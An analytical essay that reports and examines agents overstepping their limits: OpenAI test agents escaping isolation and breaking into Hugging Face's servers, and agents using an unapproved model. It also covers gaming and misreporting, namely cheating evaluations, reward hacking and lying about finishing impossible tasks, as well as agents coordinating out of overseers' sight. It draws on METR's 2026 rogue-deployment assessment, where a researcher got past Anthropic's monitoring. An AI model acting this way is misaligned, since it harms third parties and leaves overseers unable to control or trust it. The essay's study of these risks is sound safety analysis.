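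A small version of the missing experiment looks feasible. Golechha and colleagues have already trained models of two sizes on coding tasks with flawed tests and with sound ones, which covers size and objective. Someone could fill all eight cells by running the resulting models on long tasks, with a person approving each action in half the runs and nobody checking in the other half.

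## METR's assessment of agents inside four AI companies

In February and March 2026, METR, the nonprofit behind the time-horizon measurements, assessed how the drivers of accident risk combine in the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the reasoning those models write before they answer, and told it how they used and monitored agents. METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* in May.

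METR wanted to know whether such agents could start a rogue deployment (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission), and how hard one would be to stop. It organised the evidence under three conditions: means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards).

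### Means

METR drew on six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight. Agents did best where they could easily check their progress. In the MirrorCode benchmark, they had to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. METR reports that they could do this for programs that would take people weeks to recreate.

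The agents were much worse at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do. *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives several examples. Claude Opus 4.7 had four days, internet access and $5,000 to make as much money as possible, and in four runs it made nothing. In a more relevant test, a METR researcher wrote 32 strategies for subverting Anthropic's monitoring, half of them effective. Anthropic's best internal models could barely tell which ones were effective.

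According to METR, agents struggle with tasks where they can't improve by trial and error. An agent can speed up a program by trying a hundred changes and keeping the fastest version, but it can't experiment that way when hiding from an investigator. A long time horizon on software tasks is therefore poor evidence that an agent could keep a rogue deployment hidden.

### Motive

METR collected 44 incidents in which agents had overstepped their limits or deceived people, according to the newsletter article *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*. The incidents came from the companies' public reports, private disclosures to METR, and METR's own tests. METR plotted them by how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, and by how much it did to avoid detection. The incidents show that agents do such things, but not how often, because the collection doesn't include runs in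 which nothing went wrong.

Results on difficult tasks give a better idea of how often agents cheat. METR found that agents had cheated, for example by hacking the evaluation, in some of their apparently successful runs on tasks that take people many hours. When METR made one programming task hard enough, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. Companies report much lower rates for their models. 80,000 Hours attributes this to easier tasks, since cheating becomes this common only when a task is very hard or impossible. In OpenAI's test, GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for the previous model and 10% for the one before that.

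Cheating could also lead an agent to take resources. In one case, Opus 4.6 was told to use an older model, GPT-3.5, but the account it was given had no credit left. It reasoned that the scorer checked only the output, so it used a free AI model it found online instead. 80,000 Hours thinks this is the main reason an agent might now start a rogue deployment. Extra computing power helps it finish the task, or appear to, and training has rewarded it for that.

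This is good evidence of a motive for something small and brief, but much weaker evidence of one for a deployment that lasts for weeks, because an agent trying to pass a test has no further use for the computing power once it has passed. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power. It gave little weight to propensity benchmarks or staged demonstrations of misalignment, which seems reasonable because researchers sometimes have to adjust a scenario a great deal before a model misbehaves in it.

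### Opportunity

Agents inside AI companies can usually use the same tools as the employee who runs them, and may be able to start jobs on the company's computers. Some actions need more than one person's permission. At Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, two people have to approve access to a model's weights, which are the numbers that make up the model and are needed to copy it.

The companies also rely on monitoring. METR found that the most advanced models still had to reason in ordinary language to do hard tasks, so monitoring that reasoning was likely to work. Monitoring systems in use had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but the systems varied in quality.

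David Rein, a METR researcher, tested Anthropic's monitoring from the inside for three weeks by acting as a misaligned model would. He got past it with modest effort, and Anthropic fixed weaknesses as he found them. But nobody was monitoring his notes, whereas a model has to plan in reasoning that the company can read. METR thinks the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had covered his notes and brainstorming. Rein estimated that a badly misaligned model taking many rogue actions would be caught within days, or weeks at most.

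### The verdict

METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. They couldn't have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company had made shutting it down a high priority. To do so, they would have had to get a long series of steps right, including keeping logs, bills and their own written reasoning consistent with an innocent explanation. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

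METR assumed that all three conditions are necessary, so it could rule out a robust deployment because one was missing, even though it had found some evidence for the other two. It did not test this assumption, since it never compared otherwise similar agents with and without a motive. The assessment is more useful for identifying which condition was limiting the risk in March 2026. That depends on the size of the disaster, because the same agents had the means for a small deployment but not for a robust one.

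### How the conditions match the drivers

| Condition | Closest driver | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Capability | Includes the ability to work alone for a long time, which people often call autonomy |
| Motive | Goal misgeneralisation | Includes every other reason an agent might attempt harm |
| Opportunity | Autonomy, in the sense of permission and access | Also depends on the company's security and the agent's skill |

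METR's evidence fits the argument least well on motive. Most of it concerns cheating, and an agent that fakes a result because its training rewarded convincing results has learned from a misspecified reward, which is a different failure from goal misgeneralisation. The incidents therefore don't show that goal misgeneralisation gave the agents a motive.

The conditions also overlap, so changing one driver may change more than one condition. Capability affects opportunity as well as means, because whether an attempt succeeds depends on the agent's skill. Rein, for example, could use gaps in the monitoring that the models mostly could not. Autonomy can also affect motive, because people who leave agents alone for longer tend to give them harder tasks, and agents cheat more on those.

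### When safety depends on limited capability

Anthropic's own *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers similar ground. Its main claims are that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe misalignment is unlikely or would do little expected harm, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

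METR reviewed that part of the assessment in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk had been low in July. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After reading examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

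METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also relied partly on the limited capabilities of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. In a March review of the report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found several of the supporting claims weak.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why it matters which condition keeps the risk low. Suppose the risk is the product of means, motive and opportunity, and a developer can halve motive through better alignment training:

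| Means | Motive | Opportunity | Risk | Risk with motive halved | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5% | 0.25% | 0.25 points |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 22.5% | 11.25% | 11.25 points |

Better training halves the risk in both rows, but it prevents 45 times as many disasters in the second. A developer who judged alignment training by how much risk it removes today would therefore invest too little in it while the models were weak. If the training takes years to develop, work on it has to start before it appears worthwhile.

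In the first row, means is the smallest factor, so it limits the risk most and has the most room to grow. It can rise 50-fold, whereas motive and opportunity can at most double. If means reached 0.9, the developer would have to cut both motive and opportunity from 0.5 to about 0.075 to keep the risk at 0.5%.

The low figure for means also has to be right. Suppose evaluators are 90% sure that it is 0.02, but there is a 10% chance that they have missed something and it is really 0.5. The risk is then 1.7% instead of 0.5%, and about three quarters of it comes from the chance that they are wrong. Such an error is a serious possibility, because Kinniment and colleagues warn in their November update that the relevant capabilities are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. On the related risk that AI will speed up AI research itself, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section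 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the danger from the July models was low, but said that they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

It is uncertain how quickly agents' means will grow. If covert work improved like METR's software tasks, with the time horizon doubling every 3.6 months and β at 0.86, agents that succeeded 2% of the time would succeed 10% of the time about ten months later. Progress may be slower, because stealth and strategy are the hardest skills for agents to practise. 80,000 Hours points out that nobody knows whether developers can produce good strategic judgement by scaling up current methods or will need new ones. Still, OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July, in a multi-day operation that METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines.

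The calculation also assumes that motive and opportunity stay fixed as means increase. The risk would grow faster if Greenblatt is right that capability drives all three, and more slowly if developers tighten their safeguards as models improve. Anthropic's own claims imply that opportunity is higher when the motive is worse. It considers safeguards "likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from misalignment that it knows about or that appears only in certain contexts, but only "somewhat likely" to do so if the misalignment is unknown and pervasive.

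### The conditions in the International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, lists nearly the same three conditions for loss of control as METR: sufficient capabilities, a harmful propensity and an enabling deployment environment. Bengio and colleagues applied them to a much worse outcome, in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, and concluded that current systems posed no immediate risk of it. That is compatible with METR's finding that small rogue deployments were plausible, since a company that found one could shut it down.

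METR treats the quality of monitoring as part of opportunity, while Bengio and colleagues count the ability to evade monitoring as a capability. They also split autonomy into the ability to plan and act alone, which is a capability, and the permission to do so, which belongs to the environment. This matches the earlier distinction between a model's time horizon and what people let it do. Bengio and colleagues' propensity condition covers more than accidents, because it includes systems that someone has deliberately designed or instructed to undermine human control.

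In their account, the environment has three parts: what the system can reach, what it is authorised to do, and how critical the systems it interacts with are. The third part mostly determines how much damage a failure does. METR's conditions leave it out because METR considered only one kind of workplace, AI companies. If a hospital and a games studio gave an agent the same permissions and monitoring, METR's three conditions would be the same for both, although an accident at the hospital would be far worse.

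Bengio and colleagues also explain why means could rise abruptly. They list seven relevant capabilities, including deception, persuasion and self-replication, and write that loss of control would require several of them in combination over a long period. If a scenario needed four capabilities, and an agent had an independent 40% chance of managing each, it would manage all four 2.6% of the time. If each chance doubled to 80%, it would manage all four 41% of the time, a 16-fold increase. Real capabilities are unlikely to be independent, and Bengio and colleagues say that how capabilities interact is not yet well understood, which makes it hard to know when a system has crossed a dangerous threshold. Anthropic also says its own assessment is limited because capabilities or propensities could change suddenly with scale.

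Scaling can also affect propensity. Bengio and colleagues cite early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to find unwanted behaviours that their training mistakenly rewards. They also expect commercial pressure to weaken costly restrictions on access and permissions, so all three conditions could worsen together. But they think there is not enough evidence to determine whether and how today's capabilities and propensities would scale up to loss of control.

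### How far to trust the assessments

METR gave no probabilities for its three conditions, so the numbers in the calculation above can't be checked against its findings. "Plausibly" could mean anything from a few per cent to better than even. A qualitative verdict is probably the most the evidence allows. Cotra (2026), who helped lead the assessment, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has made the models safer or just taught them to do well on the benchmarks.

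The terms of the assessment may also have made the results look better than they should. Any company could withdraw secretly until it approved the release of its information, so readers would not know if a fifth company had taken part and left after seeing worrying results. The companies could also redact or anonymise their information, and METR mentioned this only where it judged the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions. METR admits that it wanted to preserve its working relationships with the companies. It sometimes held back an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. However, the companies had no right to approve the published report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements, and METR stands by its conclusions.

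The evidence is also uneven across the four companies. Only Anthropic had a METR researcher test its monitoring from the inside, so most of the detailed findings about weaknesses concern Anthropic. This doesn't mean its monitoring was worse than the others'.

The October review had different limits, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its report and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the publication process. Their doubts about the monitoring are therefore more credible than praise would have been under the same terms, but the reviewers had no independent access to confirm those doubts.

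Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can draw their own conclusions and judge the evaluators' work. This can conflict with commercial secrecy. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but it reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which outsiders can't weigh without seeing it.

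## The OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but METR found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. About four months earlier, METR had judged that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments.

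Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly set up. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), he says researchers had long warned of three conditions: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. He says all three came together in this incident "in a real system, not a laboratory". We can therefore ask whether the break-in would have happened if any one of them had been missing.

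### From stray notes to a break-in

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of them at once, without its usual safeguards against hacking, to measure the models' full ability. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software through a shared service.

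OpenAI's technical report traces the trouble back to May:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8–26 May | In training, agents with tasks they can't complete start leaving notes for one another on the shared service. Some get onto the internet |
| 26–27 June | Agents in a security test gain administrator control of the service. An alert goes off, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | The agents' traffic crashes the service. OpenAI takes it offline, fixes the flaws it has found and restarts testing |
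| 8 July | Agents in the new tests find another way to exchange messages |
| 10–11 July | Agents find login details for Hugging Face accounts and break in |
| 12–13 July | Most of the agents stop at once. Hugging Face locks out the rest |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 19–21 July | Agents in a separate test take over part of OpenAI's research systems. The resulting alert leads OpenAI to its link with Hugging Face, which it makes public |

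According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of one. They downloaded four private code repositories and a limited amount of internal data. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* reports that the company counted more than 17,600 hacking actions.

The Debrief (2026) reported at the end of July that Hugging Face had found no evidence that the agents had tampered with its public models or datasets, but was still checking whether they had reached customer or partner data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company replaced the affected credentials, brought in outside specialists and went to the police. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in an update to its first public statement that the agents had also used four accounts on other services.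 OpenAI had to rebuild part of its research systems and shut down the research model, but it reported no effect on its own customers' data.

### Why the agents attacked

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible, because the specified flaw gave no way into the program. Within hours of the first message on the main message board, agents had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any task without using the flaw. But they had read the research paper behind ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got their answers, so they spent days looking for a way to fool it. They searched Hugging Face partly because they hoped to find records that would show how the scorer worked.

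METR believes the agents were mistaken. OpenAI's scorer didn't check how they got their answers, so they could have received full marks just by submitting them.

To find out why agents joined the attack, METR had an AI model read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It tagged 97 as interested in information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' attempts, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. About 60% seemed to be motivated mainly by learning about the scorer, and about 30% by finding solutions or other agents' attempts.

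OpenAI gives a different account. It described the models in its first statement as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym", and its technical report also says they were looking for solutions online. METR's account is more detailed, but METR had no time to check the tags carefully and relied for much of its analysis on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack. The two motives also overlap, since another agent's attempt could reveal both an answer and how the scorer judged it.

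The investigation had other limits. Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and had access to about 1,300 transcripts. They couldn't run the research model themselves, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. The evidence is good enough to show that the agents were aiming to pass without doing the task as instructed, but it is less reliable on how many acted for each reason.

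### Would it have happened anyway?

| If OpenAI had used... | Would the break-in have happened? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A much weaker model | Probably not | Inference |
| Shorter runs | Less likely | Evidence that agents with more reasoning joined the message board more often; inference about the attack |
| Far fewer agents | Less likely | Inference |
| Only tasks that agents could complete | Much less likely | Evidence about which tasks agents discussed; inference about the attack |
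| Agents that kept to their instructions | No | True by definition |
| Isolation that worked | No | Nearly true by definition |

Nobody has repeated the tests with a weaker model, so we can only infer how one would have performed. The agents had to find unreported flaws in other companies' software, and a much weaker model would presumably have failed. The split between the two models doesn't help settle this because they were similar in scale. A 95% share is also little evidence of how prone a model is to launch attacks unless we know how many copies of each were running.

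One GPT-5.6 Sol agent got into a Hugging Face server by repeating a method that another agent had already used. The attack therefore depended on what the most successful agents could discover, since less capable agents could copy their methods.

A stronger model might still have carried out the attack, because it might not have been able to solve its tasks honestly. In OpenAI's own tests, no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and ExploitGym's creators believe that many of them are impossible. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were therefore about 47 times as likely to discuss a given unsolved task as a given solved one.

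This is some of the best evidence in the case because it compares agents in the same test. However, agents with unsolvable tasks also work for longer, so the figure mixes the effects of difficulty and time. Impossible tasks also aren't always necessary for this kind of behaviour. Scientific American describes a UK AI Security Institute evaluation in which some agents exceeded their instructions even when they could have completed the task as intended.

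#### Shorter or fewer runs

OpenAI gave agents different amounts of reasoning, and those with more were more likely to take part in the message board. This is better evidence of how reasoning affects behaviour than most comparisons of long and short runs, including those in the Hot Mess paper, because OpenAI, not the agents, set the amounts. However, the result only concerns joining the message board, which is very different from breaking into another company.

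The agent that founded the main message board discovered that it could write to the shared service, and seven hours later decided that its task was impossible and asked other agents for help. A time limit of a few hours would have stopped it. But other agents had already started a smaller board that day, which the founder didn't know about, and agents had done the same in May. Another agent would probably have founded a board if this one had not.

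Once the board existed, limiting each run would have done less to limit the project. About ten hours after the first message, a second agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. The founder passed its notes to this agent, which then coordinated hundreds of others. The earlier formulas for long tasks, which count the steps in a run, are based on the assumption that the work ends when the run does, but here it could continue in another run.

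The closest thing to an experiment on whether ending runs helps was unplanned. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, most of the agents on the board stopped at once, including those coordinating the attack. METR suspects that some outside process killed them. Activity fell sharply before Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out, which suggests that ending runs does help. But by then the attack was revealing little about the scorer, so the agents might have given up anyway.

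#### The intended goal

By definition, agents that only wanted to complete the task as instructed would not have attacked Hugging Face, whatever their abilities. According to the transcripts, the agents were clearly told to use only the specified flaw and warned that other approaches would fail. Agents often wrote that what they were doing was out of bounds, and then carried on. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

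A few agents held back. One recognised the attack as malicious and refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a real person for access to a dataset, although it had itself found the Hugging Face login details. These refusals made little difference because the other agents continued. If each of 1,200 agents had a 99% chance of refusing, we would still expect about 12 to go ahead. METR found a handful of agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did so.

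In preliminary experiments since the incident, OpenAI found that a model tried to compromise systems outside its task over 100 times less often when it ran with the instructions and software of OpenAI's released products. This is closer to a controlled comparison than the incident was. The wrong goal therefore seems less likely to be a fixed property of the model, since these changes removed most of the behaviour. But the experiments may not reproduce the pressure from hundreds of other agents.

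#### Isolation

If the agents had had no route to the internet, they couldn't have broken into another company. Isolation therefore looks like a fourth factor that could prevent the accident on its own. Whether it works depends partly on the first factor, because stronger agents need stronger isolation. OpenAI repaired the shared service in early July, and within days the agents had found another way out, through a flaw that the service's developer didn't know about.

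Part of the failure came from OpenAI's setup rather than the agents' skill. OpenAI had given them all the same password for the shared service, so they could build the first message board without exploiting any flaw. Separate passwords and separate storage might have kept even very capable agents apart for longer.

### Why sharing changed the risk

Keeping agents apart from one another turned out to matter as much as keeping them off the internet. METR thinks the agents reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability could not have reached alone. In the attack, one agent found the login details and a way to read private files, and another then ran its own code on a Hugging Face server.

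Sharing discoveries can make a break-in much more likely. Suppose a break-in requires three separate discoveries, and each agent has an independent 1% chance of making each one. Agents that can't communicate succeed only if one of them makes all three, whereas agents that share can combine discoveries from different runs.

| Number of agents | Chance of a break-in if isolated | Chance if they share discoveries |
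|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001% | 0.09% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 99.99% |

Going from 10 agents to 100 multiplies the risk by about 10 if the agents are isolated and by nearly 300 if they can communicate. The number of agents and the failure of isolation amplify each other, but the risk can't be calculated by multiplying a separate factor for each, because the effect of adding agents depends on whether they can communicate. When they can, the risk has a threshold around 100 agents, and adding more after 1,000 makes hardly any difference.

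The numbers are invented, but the agents' behaviour also had a threshold. About 20% of the agents on the message board were taking part in the attack before one of them confirmed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. Participation then rose to over 90% in a few hours.

This also limits what we can learn from the figure of 700. Most of these agents joined after seeing that others had found a way in, so they provide far fewer than 700 independent observations of how such a model behaves, perhaps closer to one.

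### What kind of wrong goal it was

In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the system "did exactly what it was built to do" and didn't fail. In their view, anyone who gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways of reaching it and leaves the rules unenforced should expect harmful shortcuts.

They are right that OpenAI didn't enforce the rules, but the agents were pursuing a passing score rather than the literal task they had been given. The task was to get in through one specified flaw, and agents wrote repeatedly that they were doing something else.

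OpenAI calls this reward hacking, which fits the usual definition, except that these were tests rather than training, so no reward was at stake. The agents behaved as if the score mattered anyway, probably because it had mattered in training. When OpenAI reviewed its training records, it found that cheating had become more common during the runs that produced the research model. In one case, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original and earned a reward for it. Agents also earned rewards for getting round missing tools by probing systems they weren't supposed to touch.

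The main fault was probably in the rewards rather than in goal misgeneralisation, because "pass by any means" didn't match the intended goal even in training. The model seems to have learned what its training rewarded, much as the Olmo models learned to cheat on flawed coding tests, and then applied it in a new setting.

The agents' habit of helping one another is a better candidate for goal misgeneralisation. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, and in that setting the designers want agents to help one another. OpenAI believes the habit then spread to situations where agents were supposed to work alone. Even this example is imperfect, because some training runs also rewarded agents for communicating through improvised channels.

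It is also hard to explain by score-seeking alone why some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own attempts in order to give the others information about the scorer. Many of them thought they had already disqualified themselves by seeing an answer they shouldn't have, so they may have felt they had little to lose. But one agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated, then went ahead after others urged it to.

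Tucker and colleagues object to reading such messages as evidence of motives at all. They say a model's written reasoning only reflects what text is plausible given its training and the situation. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, said in Amanpour and Company's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026) that much of the agents' language resembled hackers' message boards from the early 2000s, which may have been in their training data.

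That is a good reason not to infer feelings or loyalty from the agents' messages. It is a weaker reason to deny that they had a goal, because the definitions of goal misgeneralisation discussed earlier depend on behaviour. Agents concentrated on the tasks they couldn't pass and tried one route after another to the same end, and one coordinator lost interest in Hugging Face when it turned out to be no use for changing the test. We could describe all this as goal-directed without reading the agents' reasoning. According to a passage that Tucker and colleagues quote, the UN panel uses words such as "goal" and "cheat" in this limited sense, though they complain that the panel doesn't always do so.

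The written reasoning is more useful for deciding whether an agent knew it was out of bounds. The Decoder reports that, according to METR, Anthropic has had similar incidents in which agents escaped their test environments to cheat. If an agent in such a test attacked a real company because it believed the company was part of the exercise, its goal might still be exactly what the designers wanted. Only its understanding of the situation would be wrong, and telling it clearly which systems were real might be enough to stop it. Many of OpenAI's agents already knew that Hugging Face was off limits, so clearer boundaries alone would probably have helped less.

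### An organisational failure?

Khlaaf rejects the description of the agents as "going rogue". In her account, OpenAI trained models to attack computer systems and to collaborate, gave them an impossible task, and put them in an insecure environment without monitoring. She compares the incident to Chernobyl, where a reactor ran out of control without being intelligent. She argues that talk of rogue agents makes OpenAI's models look powerful while excusing the company. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* makes a similar case, and Tucker and colleagues want to rely more on ordinary corporate liability.

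The timeline supports much of this. In May, OpenAI's staff noticed agents using the message board and getting onto the internet. In June, they knew that a test was using the shared service in the same way and let it continue. OpenAI took the service offline after the crash in July and restarted the tests two days later, when the managers responsible for incidents still hadn't understood what the message board meant. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

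Khlaaf overstates two points, though. OpenAI did have some monitoring, which raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July, and the larger failure was in how people responded. Khlaaf also says OpenAI set an impossible task "just to see what happens", whereas METR describes the impossible tasks as unintentional. ExploitGym's creators had said that some tasks might be impossible, so OpenAI could still have been careless about them.

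A different organisational reading comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose book *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow argued that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody foresees and are so tightly linked that a failure spreads before anyone can stop it.

The first feature fits well. A service for installing software became a message board through a chance combination of impossible tasks, a shared password and training in teamwork. The second fits less well, because more than two weeks passed between the June alert and the end of the attack. However, once agents had found a way into Hugging Face, hundreds joined within hours.

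If Khlaaf is right that OpenAI neglected basic precautions, taking them should prevent the next accident. If the accident was normal in Perrow's sense, extra precautions may only change how the next one happens, and it would be safer to run fewer such systems or link them less closely. The agents found a new way out within days of OpenAI's repairs, which is some evidence for Perrow's view, though the repairs may just have been poor.

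The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI accepts part of the organisational reading, calling neglected cybersecurity the "default interpretation and immediate lesson" of the incident. It is more worried that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do, so that safeguards designed today may not work once agents can plan around them. The summary of the panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* adds that stopping these agents doesn't show that people will keep control of more capable ones. The panel gives no probability for a severe loss of control.

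METR couldn't determine which reading was right, because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards and how the behaviour arose in training from the investigation. Khlaaf criticises such voluntary audits, in which a company chooses its auditor and what the auditor sees. METR has called for companies to log these incidents and investigate the worst ones, including how the agents' motives arose from both training and the conditions in which they ran. Such an investigation would cover most of what Khlaaf wants to know, if the investigators were independent.

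The two readings differ mainly over blame. OpenAI's managers chose how capable the agents were, how many ran and for how long, what their training rewarded and how well the test isolated them, so every driver was also an organisational decision. We can hold OpenAI responsible for all of them and still ask which would have been the most reliable to change. Isolation was probably the quickest to fix, but it will need fixing again if capability keeps growing.

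### What one incident can show about multiplication

The incident shows that such accidents can happen outside artificial scenarios, but it can't show that the drivers multiply each other's effects. Testing that fully, with isolation as a fourth factor and each factor either favourable or unfavourable, would take 16 combinations. The break-in is an example of only one, in which all four were unfavourable. Risk would be high in that case whether the factors add, multiply, must all be present, or only matter past a threshold.

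Bengio's observation that the three conditions came together also does not show that all of them were necessary. The incident allows a few partial comparisons, such as with the agent that tried and failed to reach the internet on 8 May, but none of them isolates the effect of a single condition.

The break-in does show that the factors weren't independent. OpenAI trained the research model for persistence, which helps with long tasks but, OpenAI says, can also amplify misalignment. One decision therefore raised both the agents' ability to work alone and their inclination to cheat. When factors share a cause in this way, multiplying their separately estimated averages gives too low a figure.

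We also can't infer from one incident how close we are to something much worse. Amanpour and Company quoted Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, as saying that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating known six months earlier. Khlaaf disagreed. Cotra's remark conveys alarm clearly enough, but if a takeover requires several conditions at once, there is no obvious scale for measuring how close we are to one.

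Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, describes agents that again used the shared service as a message board and others that uploaded files to public websites to share them. She also reports that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page as a message board. None of the six incidents seemed as serious as the break-in. They show that agents improvised ways to communicate more than once, but, as with METR's earlier collection of 44 incidents, there is no count of the runs in which nothing went wrong.

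OpenAI may already have the data for a better test. It ran tens of thousands of agents on more than one model, with different amounts of reasoning, on tasks that models had solved before and tasks that none had. It could use those records to calculate how often agents tried to get out of their test environment in each combination, and whether the effects of longer reasoning and an unsolvable task add or multiply. It would have to count only what each agent did before finding the message board, because after that the agents were influencing one another. The published figures aren't enough to show whether the effects add or multiply, because they give the effect of each factor separately.
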